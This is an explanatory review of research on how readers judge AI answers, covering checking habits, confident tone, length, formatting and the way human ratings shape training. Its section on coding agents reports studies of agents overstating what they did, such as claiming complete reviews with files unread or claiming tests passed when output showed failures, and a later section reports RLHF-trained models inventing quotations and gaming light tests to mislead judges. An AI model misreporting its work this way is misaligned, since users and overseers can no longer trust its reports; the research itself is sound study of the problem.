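The 52% error rate is out of date. Kabir and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. AI companies have since moved on to tests in which a model must fix a real problem in an existing software project. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that on one of these tests, SWE-bench Verified, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80.6% of the problems and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 95%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder test of work at a computer's command line, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%.

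These scores don't give a new error rate for Stack Overflow questions, but 52% is not a fair figure for current systems. The 39%, by contrast, describes readers. Better models make fewer errors for readers to miss, but the errors that remain may be harder to spot.

Kabir's participants read short answers with the code in front of them, but many programmers now give an AI agent a whole task and come back later to a finished program and a summary. They have much more to check and may see little of how the agent produced the program.

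### Conversations that produce finished work

Kabir's team asked participants to judge correctness, but nobody prompts people to do this in everyday use. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, looked for signs of checking in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. It published the results in February as the AI Fluency Index, a measure of skill at using AI. An AI model recorded whether each conversation showed any of 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or questioning Claude's reasoning.

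In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, a finished item such as a document, program or interactive tool. People gave more direction in these conversations. They were more likely than other users to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5) and provide examples (13.4). But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question Claude's reasoning by asking it to explain (3.1).

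The gaps are small, but with this many conversations, chance alone is unlikely to explain them. Most of the behaviours varied by 1 to 5 points from day to day during the week. Still, there was some reason to expect the opposite result, because people making artifacts refined their work more than others did, and people who refined their work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't.

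Anthropic offers three possible explanations:

- The artifact looks polished and works on the surface, so people treat it as finished.
- People may ask for artifacts in tasks where facts matter less, such as designing the look of an app rather than analysing a legal question.
- People may check artifacts outside the chat by running the code, testing the app or showing a draft to a colleague.

The extra direction may also explain part of the result. When users have already described the goal, the format and a few examples, Claude has less context to miss, so they have less to point out later. That would explain the largest of the three falls, but it less easily explains the drop in fact-checking.

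Comparing different kinds of artifact would help separate these explanations. Users can test a program by running it, but they can't check a report's claims that way. The drop in questioning should therefore be larger for programs than for documents if outside testing explains it, but should also appear for documents if polish does. Anthropic's published comparison groups all artifacts together, and the company says its results are only correlations. Its sample also probably contains many early adopters, who may check more or less than most people.

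### Failures that users do not mention

A chat log in which the user questions nothing is worrying only if the AI system got something wrong. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined both users' reactions and the system's failures in about 27,000 conversations between the public and ChatGPT from May 2023 to July 2025. The researchers used AI models to rate each user's skill and look for failures. They called a failure visible if the user reacted to it, and invisible if the conversation seemed to go well but missed what the user needed. In one type of invisible failure, which they call the confidence trap, the system states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it.

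The most skilled users had more failures than the least skilled, but a much smaller share of their failures were invisible. Multiplying the failure rate by the share of failures that were invisible gives the share of all conversations that contained an invisible failure.

| | Conversations with a failure | Share of failures that were invisible | Conversations with an invisible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
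| Most skilled users | 64% | 22% | About 14% |
| Least skilled users | 24% | 86% | About 21% |

Skilled users had more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks, with an average difficulty of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. Skilled users were also more likely to recover at least partly when something went wrong.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. The AI models rated users' skill and identified failures from the same conversations, and they counted pushing back as a sign of skill and passive acceptance as a sign of a lack of it. A user who objects to an error therefore tends to be rated as more skilled, and the objection also makes the failure visible. So the study can't show that teaching people to push back would help them catch more errors. The AI models may also have missed errors that users didn't object to, which would make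 the least skilled users' failure rate look too low.

"Invisible" also describes only what the log shows. A user may spot a mistake, close the window and look elsewhere. In an earlier paper on the same collection of chats, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), Potts and Sudhof note that most conversations contain only one message from the user, so there is no later message in which the user could object. They still found invisible failures in longer conversations, though less often. In a comparison, newer models failed much less often, but the great majority of their failures were still invisible.

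### Overstated reports from coding agents

When people delegate a long task to an AI agent, they often judge the result by the agent's own report. In it, the agent might claim to have fixed a fault, run the tests and finished the job, which makes the work look more complete. But people can check these claims against a full record of what the agent did, unlike most claims in a chatbot's answer.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compared 435 agent reports from real programming sessions with the record of each session. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported. The rest of such a report may be accurate, and an unsupported claim may happen to be true, but some of the claims concerned the main point of the task. In one session, a user reported that a program couldn't find its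 database tables, and the agent said its changes would create them. The user restarted the program and got the same errors, because the agent's new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run.

The team also studied 339 claims in the agent's reports that it admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated the task's success. Sorting out a problem took 4.3 more messages from the user on average, plus about 13 minutes of the agent's working time. These figures exclude the time users spent reading and thinking, and they cover only errors that users caught.

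*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 recent models on OverclaimBench, which uses review tasks such as checking a billing system for security problems or vetting a set of mathematical proofs. The models had room to read all the files and were asked to say how they had scoped the review. In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the agent left at least one file entirely unread. It then claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the unread files in 213, and admitted the gap in 152.

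An agent's claim to have read everything was therefore poor evidence that it had. Even if all 366 complete reviews had made this claim, only 47% of such claims would have been true. The likelihood ratio is at most 1.9, since 53% of incomplete reviews also claimed to be complete. Smyth and colleagues had planted faults in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

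The problem persisted in stronger models. Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47 of 100 runs, more than any other model, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of the other 53. Grok-4.6 made only eight such claims, but in 54 runs its report didn't mention the unopened files. A reader who looks only for false statements would miss most of Grok's misleading reports.

Agents' admissions of failure are more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared the coding agents' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they resemble the pattern for hedges in chatbot answers. A reader can usually believe an agent that says something is unfinished, but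 should look for evidence that the rest works.

That evidence has to be about the final version of the code. In four of the six unsupported reports on building a new agent, the builder said that the code worked or that it had verified the code, but it had never run the final version. A test result from an earlier version can make such a report look well supported.

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tested what coding agents are like to work with, and examined their status claims as part of this. Each agent completed 16 programming tasks twice, once with a relaxed simulated user and once with a rude one, and an AI judge reviewed each agent's 32 sessions. For an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the judge found inaccurate, overstated or poorly supported status claims in 16 of the 32 sessions. In some sessions, the agent said that tests had passed when the output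 available to it showed failures.

This 50% figure comes from one of the weaker agents in the test, working only on Java tasks. Podivilov and colleagues, who develop a coding agent of their own, had not yet formally compared the AI judge with human reviewers. Across 15 systems, those the judge rated more pleasant to work with also tended to pass more objective checks, with a correlation of 0.66. The pleasantness rating covered accuracy as well as clarity and tone, so the correlation doesn't show that a pleasant manner alone is a sign of good work, but it fits the earlier point that presentation may help to tell strong systems from weak ones.

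These studies show how often a reader who relied on the report would be misled, but none measured how often human readers believed a false report. The problem grows when one agent passes its report to another, because the person at the end may see only the last summary.

### Polished drafts passed between colleagues

A worker who gets a draft from an AI system knows that nobody has checked it yet. If the worker forwards it to a colleague without reading it, the colleague may assume from the sender's name and the tidy prose that somebody has checked it.

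Microsoft employees described this problem in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed 1,534 of them about what counted as good and bad practice when a colleague used AI on work that reached them, and about 990 gave usable answers.

Of these, 630 (64%) said that the sender should read and verify the work first. Another common complaint, from 187 people (19%), was that the sender saved time by leaving the checking, shortening or rewriting to the recipient. One person objected to polished drafts in which "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". Another said that AI had made plausible-looking work easy to produce, so the colleagues who mattered most were now those who caught wrong assumptions before the work went out.

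When recipients can no longer take polish as a sign of effort, they look for other signs of care. In the survey, 76 people treated stock AI phrasing or formatting as a sign that nobody had reviewed the work. This test misses work whose sender fixed the wording but did not check the figures.

Of the respondents, 118 (12%) said good practice included disclosing that AI was involved and how much it had done, and 48 (5%) wanted to know which parts the sender had checked. Fourteen people complained about colleagues who attached a note asking the reader to verify the AI's work, because this left the reader to do the checking that the sender had skipped.

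The survey records what people at one technology company expect of each other, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. It doesn't show how many unchecked drafts circulate or how many contain errors. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a separate survey of US desk workers in which 38% said they had received poor AI-generated work, and estimated that dealing with it took them 3.4 hours a month. These figures are also self-reported, and recipients can count only the poor work they recognised.

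### What people say about checking

Most people who use AI know that it makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people chosen to match the US population, in which 70% said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents also seemed to distinguish good grammar from correct facts, since 30% thought AI never makes typing or grammatical errors, but only 11% thought it never gets facts wrong.

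The survey asked an open question about whether, why and how people checked AI results. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 669 (75%) said they checked at least sometimes, including 117 (13%) who said "always". Another 216 (24%) said they rarely or never checked. The number of usable answers was close to the number of people in the sample who used AI at all. The 669 who reported checking were 45% of everyone surveyed.

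This can be consistent with Anthropic's finding that people check finished work less, because a survey answer describes a person's habits across many conversations and a chat log records only one. Someone who checks the AI's answer in one conversation out of ten can truthfully say that they check sometimes, even though the other nine logs will show no sign of it.

Many checks would not appear in a chat log. A quarter of the usable answers described comparing AI results with other sources, often through a search engine. This makes Anthropic's third explanation more plausible, although searching for a fact is different from testing an app. People may also overstate how much they check because it sounds responsible. Neither study compared what the same people said and did, so the size of any gap is unknown.

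Reported checking is also a poor measure of how many errors people find, because "checking" can mean anything from reading an answer through for anything that seems off to looking up every claim. All 12 programmers in Kabir's study tested code from at least one answer, but as a group they still missed about four in ten of the errors.

People who don't check AI output gave understandable reasons. Some used AI only for fun or for things that didn't matter much. Others used it to save time and said that checking would defeat the purpose. Some trusted AI because it draws on so much information from the internet.

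A more troubling habit is to check only when something looks wrong. Ninety-nine people (11%) said they check if a result seems suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this fails when an answer contains only errors that are hard to spot. A polished answer also has no obvious flaws to prompt a closer look, and people who know little about the subject are unlikely to notice a contradiction.

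Some respondents had checked carefully at first and stopped once they trusted the results. If a system is right 95% of the time, a user who checks each of the first 20 answers has about a one in three chance of finding no errors, and may then reasonably decide that checking is a waste of time.

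## Testing which features of presentation mislead readers

Experiments can isolate the effect of polish by changing the style of an answer and leaving its content alone.

### Crossing style with correctness

The saver's question about $10,000 at 6% interest could be one item in such an experiment. The experimenter writes four answers, one with the right total and one with the wrong total in each style.

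| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | Heading, three numbered steps, $13,489 in bold | Heading, three numbered steps, $13,000 in bold |
| Plain | The same steps in one loose paragraph, ending in $13,489 | The same steps in one loose paragraph, ending in $13,000 |

Each reader sees one of the four versions, chosen at random, along with answers to dozens of other questions, and marks each answer right or wrong. Without random assignment, the hardest questions might have the polished answers, and their difficulty would look like an effect of style.

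It is hard to vary the style of an answer while keeping its content fixed. The hesitant answer in the original example contained a hint about where its mistake was, so a saver who double-checked it may have been responding to the hint rather than the rough style. In a fair test, the plain answer can include such a hint only if the polished one does too.

Polishing with an AI model creates a similar problem, since the model might change "may" to "is" while tidying a sentence. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), participants compared human-written scientific findings with a model's rewrites and judged which version stated the claim more confidently. An experimenter testing the effect of grammar or layout could first run the same comparison on the test answers to check that polishing hasn't also changed how confident they sound.

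### Sensitivity and the readiness to reject

Psychologists combine the error detection rate and the false alarm rate using signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people tell two kinds of thing apart. The method works for any task with a right answer. *A dynamic backrest may help accommodate trunk movement* (2026), a comparison of office chairs, uses it to score proofreading. Correcting a misspelled word is a hit, and leaving it alone is a miss. Changing a correct word is a false alarm, and leaving it alone is a correct rejection.

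The measure of sensitivity is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(error detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes about 0.52 and 30% becomes about −0.52. A reader who rejects right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, and a higher d′ means the reader is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

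Suppose that one group reads only polished answers and another only plain ones, with these invented results:

| | Polished answers | Plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection rate | 60% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 30% |
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.05 |

Readers of plain answers rejected ten more wrong answers in every hundred than readers of polished answers did, but they also rejected ten more right answers in every hundred. They were more inclined to reject any answer, and no better at telling right from wrong. The first row alone is therefore misleading, because it suggests that polish made errors harder to catch.

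Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, readers of plain answers catch 70 errors instead of 60, but they also reject 270 correct answers instead of 180. Catching ten more errors with 90 more false alarms may be worthwhile for drug doses, but probably not for restaurant suggestions.

A second measure, the criterion, describes readers' general readiness to reject answers, with a higher value meaning a stronger lean towards accepting them. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), which reports an experiment in which people picked out the AI's answer or the human's from a pair, calculates it as minus half the sum of the two z values. In the invented example, the criterion is 0.29 for the polished answers and 0 for the plain ones.

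Polish could also do a different kind of harm by making errors harder to recognise. For example, if the readers of polished answers had caught 60% of the errors but raised false alarms on 30% of the right answers, their d′ would be only 0.78. Telling them to be more suspicious would not fix that, because they would just reject more right answers along with the wrong ones.

These measures need a lot of data. With 100 judgements in each of the four cells, the difference between the two d′ values is uncertain by about 0.5 in either direction, even if every judgement is independent. An experiment of that size could detect a large loss of sensitivity but would probably miss a moderate one.

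### Grammar and ease of reading

Researchers first studied fluent but wrong output in machine translation. A reader who doesn't know the original language can judge a translation's grammar but not its accuracy. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) gives the example of "Habían varias pantallas chicas", a Spanish sentence about small screens, translated as "There were several girls in glasses", which contains no sign of the mistake.

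*Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) tested how clumsy translations and smooth but wrong ones affect trust. In the study, 89 people in the United States read five translated news passages, presented as the work of a single translation system. Everyone saw the same good translations of the first three passages and the last. The fourth translation was good for one group, clumsy but roughly accurate for another, and smooth but wrong for the third. After rating each translation, participants saw a human translation of the same passage and rated the system again.

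The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, but trust recovered as soon as participants saw another good translation. After the fluent but wrong translation, trust fell by only 0.21, which could be due to chance. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the opposite, thinking people would feel cheated when they learned that a convincing translation had misled them.

They had also asked participants a question about the meaning of each passage to check that they were misled, and the analysis of the misled group includes only those who had taken in the wrong meaning. Yet average trust in the misleading translation itself didn't fall after participants saw the human version (3.00 before, 3.11 after). The survey didn't test whether participants understood the human version, so they may not have read it closely enough to notice that it contradicted the machine's.

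The study was a pilot with one example of each kind of error. Its clumsy passage was also fairly inaccurate, and so hard to follow that half of the participants who had understood everything else got its meaning wrong. They had good reason to trust the system less, whatever they thought of its grammar. No passage was both clumsy and badly wrong, so the study did not test every combination of style and correctness. It shows that people react strongly to text they can see is bad, but not that good grammar makes them more likely to miss errors they could otherwise have caught.

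Older translation systems often produced clumsy output and rarely produced smooth but misleading passages. Such passages made up 434 of the 43,911 segments (1%) that people rated at a major translation conference in 2016. Current models seldom write clumsily, so it is now more useful to ask whether readers prefer an easy-to-read version to a faithful one.

In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 306 people, who saw each translation next to its source. Some read simple stories and others read difficult literary and philosophical prose. For each kind of text, some participants saw a translation that an AI model had written to be easy to read, and others saw the same translation after the researchers had revised it to keep more of the original meaning.

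Readers of the simple stories rated the faithful version higher than the easy one, and readers of the difficult prose showed no reliable preference. If ease of reading had determined the ratings, readers should have preferred the easy version, especially for difficult texts. Seeing the source seems to have helped only those who could understand it well enough to notice what was missing.

Participants rated overall quality and did not search for errors. The easy-to-read translation was always the less faithful one, so the result can't show how people would have rated a translation that was both easy to read and faithful. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that readers simply reward whatever is easiest to read.

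### Confident tone

The evidence that confident wording changes what readers believe is much stronger. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the United States each read AI answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some groups saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. These models are now old, but the experiments were mainly about readers.

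In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Readers scored between 0.59 and 0.60, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.3 if the estimates for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal spread.

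The models' own confidence was a better guide, scoring about 0.75 to 0.78. The researchers measured it using the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible answer as it produces text, which users don't normally see. The explanations conveyed little of this information, so readers could not tell an answer with a high probability from one that was close to a guess.

Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy, partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered only 55% and 50% of their sets correctly. A reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been overconfident on these questions even if their general opinion of chatbots was reasonable.

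In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that varied in tone and length. The researchers told the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none, which made nine versions of each answer. Different participants saw different versions of the same question, in roughly equal numbers, so an answer was no more likely to be right when it sounded sure. The experiment is close to the crossed design, except that readers gave probabilities instead of marking answers right or wrong.

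Readers' confidence rose with each step in assertiveness, from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure", for all three models. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect versus no effect, was over 100 for each step. This is very strong evidence that assertiveness affects readers' confidence.

Changing the tone sometimes changed the content too. One question asks what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common after they collide and stick together. The right answer is velocity. When GPT-3.5 had to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, although they were stuck together. A reader who then doubted the answer may have been responding to this objection rather than to the words "not completely sure". The versions without an explanation avoid this problem because "I am sure that the answer is [A]" and "I am not sure that the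 answer is [A]" differ only in the certainty they express.

A friendly tone, like a confident one, may mislead readers. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a study in which people were more likely to trust misinformation from a more conversational chatbot.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Readers who trust "I am sure" more than "I am not sure" are interpreting the words correctly. They are misled when the words have little to do with how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues therefore examined what would happen if the models' wording expressed certainty only when it was justified.

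They then reanalyzed the second experiment, keeping only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For example, they kept a "not sure" version if the model had given its answer a low probability and dropped it if the probability was high. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy than with the default explanations, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better. This was true for all three models, although people's estimates generally remained less accurate than the models' own.

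The readers relied on tone as before and had not become more critical, but tone was now a better indicator of whether an answer was correct. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence makes a confident tone stronger evidence that an answer is correct, but only to the extent that the internal confidence predicts correctness.

Because the matched result comes from sorting old ratings, no participant used a system whose tone was consistently reliable. People who used one might learn to rely more on its wording, or might stop checking anything that sounded confident. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to suit their data, though they report that other settings gave similar results.

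Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge its answers but didn't make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice groups, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know which other answer to choose.

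People who rated their knowledge of a topic highly were not reliably better at spotting the model's errors in it. Outside an experiment, though, readers who learn that an answer is doubtful can look it up or ask someone, so wording that accurately conveys doubt should be most useful there.

### Length

The same experiment gives causal evidence about how length affects readers' confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the answers with no explanation had about nine. Readers were more confident in answers with a long explanation than a short one (Bayes factor 25), and more confident with a short one than with none (Bayes factor over 100).

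The longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, and the data were about four times more likely if the true difference was zero than if it was not. Length therefore made people more willing to believe right and wrong answers alike, much as polish does in the invented example.

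Steyvers and colleagues take this as a sign that people process explanations superficially and use length as a shortcut. More charitably, people used to human explanations may reasonably expect a wrong answer to be harder to justify at length than a right one, though this expectation fails with a language model. A preference for longer explanations may also influence the models when companies pay people to rate AI answers.

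A smaller study of length got a different result. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking problems with answers of 42 to 150 words written by GPT-5. Eight answers were right. In the other seven, the researchers kept the reasoning but changed the conclusion so that it no longer followed. Participants judged whether each answer was correct. The table shows the team's estimated rates and the d′ calculated from them.

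| Length of answer | Error detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% | 28.5% | −0.12 |
| Medium | 54.2% | 18.9% | 0.99 |
| Long | 30.7% | 20.5% | 0.32 |

Participants who saw short answers rejected correct ones slightly more often than wrong ones, so they showed no ability to tell the two apart. Those who saw medium-length answers told them apart fairly well. They caught more errors and also rejected fewer correct answers, so a general readiness to reject can't explain the difference in error detection.

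The study had too few wrong answers to show that there is an ideal length. It divided seven among three lengths, so each group contained about two or three errors, and a single error that was easy to spot could produce the whole pattern. The lengths also varied from problem to problem instead of being assigned at random, so nobody saw the same problem with a shorter or longer answer. Even the researchers' own estimates are very uncertain, with detection rates between 13% and 42% for short answers and between 36% and 71% for medium ones.

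Detection rates were low, although the errors should have been visible without any outside knowledge. Some participants noticed them, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". More often, participants accepted the conclusion even though the steps above it supported the opposite one.

### Formatting and apparent completeness

Friedman and colleagues note that few researchers have examined how the structure of an AI answer, such as paragraphs or bullet points, affects how people evaluate it. None of the experiments on AI answers described above varied formatting alone, though it should be the easiest feature to test, because a program can remove headings, bold type and bullet points without changing a word.

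The closest causal evidence comes from the psychology experiments on colour contrast, which suggest that layout affects how good an answer looks more than how true it seems. If numbered steps help readers find errors, an experiment that varies formatting and correctness independently would show a higher d′ for the formatted answers, meaning that readers were better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones.

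Apparent completeness is harder to separate from content, because adding a missing part really does make an answer more complete. Steyvers and colleagues come closest to testing it. They found that adding a short explanation to a bare answer, which makes it look more complete, made readers more confident. But the explanation also made the answer longer and gave readers a reason to believe it, so the effect may not come from apparent completeness.

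A cleaner test would change only the report's claim that the review was complete. Many of the coding agents in OverclaimBench said they had reviewed every file when they hadn't. An experimenter could delete that claim from half of these agents' reports and see whether readers then searched harder for gaps. Adding the same claim to some of the reports from complete reviews would help show how often readers suspect gaps that don't exist.

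In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three researchers scored answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat without knowing which chatbot had written which. They tended to give higher scores to long, dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links were broken. They also complained that some answers were too brief, even though those answers covered everything in the question.

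One question was about the changes introduced by a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly said that the charter did not exist, but then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators objected to the list. The answer may have misled them by looking complete, but there was no shorter version for comparison, so they might have missed the problem in that too.

### Workload and time pressure

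Checking takes effort, so people with more work or less time might rely more on polish. Oliveira and colleagues report that as the tasks became denser, their evaluators relied more and more on surface cues and let well-written errors pass.

Their study is weak evidence for that claim because they did not vary the workload on its own. The evaluation had three rounds, each with a different type of question and a different scoring form. The number of questions fell from ten to seven to six, and the team simplified the form to make the work easier. A change in the evaluators' behaviour could therefore have come from the new questions, the new form or tiredness with the project. The three evaluators also belonged to the research team and knew the purpose of the study.

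Better evidence shows that time affects judgement in general. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) compared people who had enough time for a task with people who did not, and varied when they could use an AI model. Those with enough time were better at judging whether material was relevant, how trustworthy it was and what position it took.

Access to AI seemed to reduce that benefit. Among people with enough time, those who could use the model throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without access. The researchers advise caution because the effect was modest and access made no reliable difference to the other two judgements. People with access may have scored lower because they paid less attention to the credibility of sources when they always had the model to rely on.

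That experiment did not vary polish, so hurried readers may have done worse just because they read less. To test whether time pressure makes people rely on surface cues, an experimenter would have to add it to the crossed design as a third factor, giving some readers two minutes per answer and others ten. If hurried readers rely more on polish, they should show a larger gap than unhurried readers between how often they accept polished answers and how often they accept plain ones.

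## Grading AI answers without rewarding style

Companies and researchers ask people to compare AI answers, then use their preferences to rank models and train new ones. If the raters favour polish, polished models will rise in the rankings and training will make models more polished, whether or not they become more accurate.

### How a rater's preference enters a model

The best-known way to train a chatbot on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a separate program, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answer raters will prefer. The reward model then scores new answers, and training adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score higher.

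Suppose most raters choose the tidier of the two answers to the savings question. Both totals are wrong, so these choices contain no information about compound interest. But the reward model can still learn from them that raters prefer answers with headings and flat statements. It can learn about correctness only from pairs in which the raters recognised the correct answer.

Even a mild preference for tidy layout can have a large effect. A rater may favor the tidier answer only when two answers seem about equally good, but a reward model trained on those ratings will score every tidy answer a little higher. A chatbot can also learn to add headings far more easily than it can learn facts it lacks.

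### Factual errors that raters miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well raters' scores reflect errors. One group of crowd workers marked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, and another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so training a model on such ratings discourages refusals more than factual errors.

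The raters' general impression of an answer also affected their error marks. The researchers included some answers that a model had written for a different request. Such answers can still be factually correct, and the researchers instructed raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked more factual errors in these answers.

In a further experiment, Hosking's team varied the style of 1,500 answers by giving the models hidden instructions. Low-assertiveness answers had to sound cautious and uncertain, as if written by someone who didn't know the topic, while high-assertiveness answers had to sound authoritative and persuasive. Answers in two other styles had to use either short, simple words, as if for a child, or long words and technical terms. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers marked 300 of the answers themselves as an estimate of the truth. The table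 shows the share of answers marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Style requested | Marked wrong by crowd workers | Marked wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Even if every answer the crowd workers marked as wrong really was wrong, they caught only about one in eleven of the errors in assertive answers, compared with about one in five in answers with no style instruction and just over half in uncertain ones. Complex language had little effect on their marking.

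The gap between crowd workers and researchers is large, but its exact size is uncertain. The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only 48 to 60 answers per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could see each answer's style. The crowd workers' figures are based on the majority mark from four people, so one careful rater who spotted an error could be outvoted.

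The instructions changed the content as well as the tone. Uncertain answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues is better evidence that tone itself affects belief. Hosking and colleagues add that asking raters specifically about factual errors doesn't remove the influence of tone.

Hosking's team also found that more assertive answers received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. The team treats this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models differed in other ways too.

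### Training a model to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In a programming task, the model wrote code for a difficult problem, and ten students had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

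For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

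The table shows the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that the judges accepted. It covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

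Meanwhile, the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first experiment, the judges were wrong about 58.5% of answers after the model was trained, which is worse than tossing a coin. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they were not putting in less effort. The students spent slightly longer on each program after training, 558 seconds compared with 540.

In the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Before training, a model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, one model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of statistics, and a judge cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

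The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so polish does not explain the programming result. These programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on their own tests instead of following the code. Training had rewarded whatever passed a light check, and one of the programs passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was easier to read and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed in an obvious way.

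In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the results. They found that the training code cut the reading passages so short that about 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were never given the passages. Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound right but has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

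They reran the training with Chatbot Arena votes, this time giving both the model and the reward model the full passages. They also used a newer model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, while the original model's had stayed close to chance. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed low but no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened passages were therefore not the only cause of the original result.

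Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human judging or rerun the other two experiments, and they agree that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead. Wen's team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model, because busy people can't check a long article either. The false-acceptance rates describe these particular models, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

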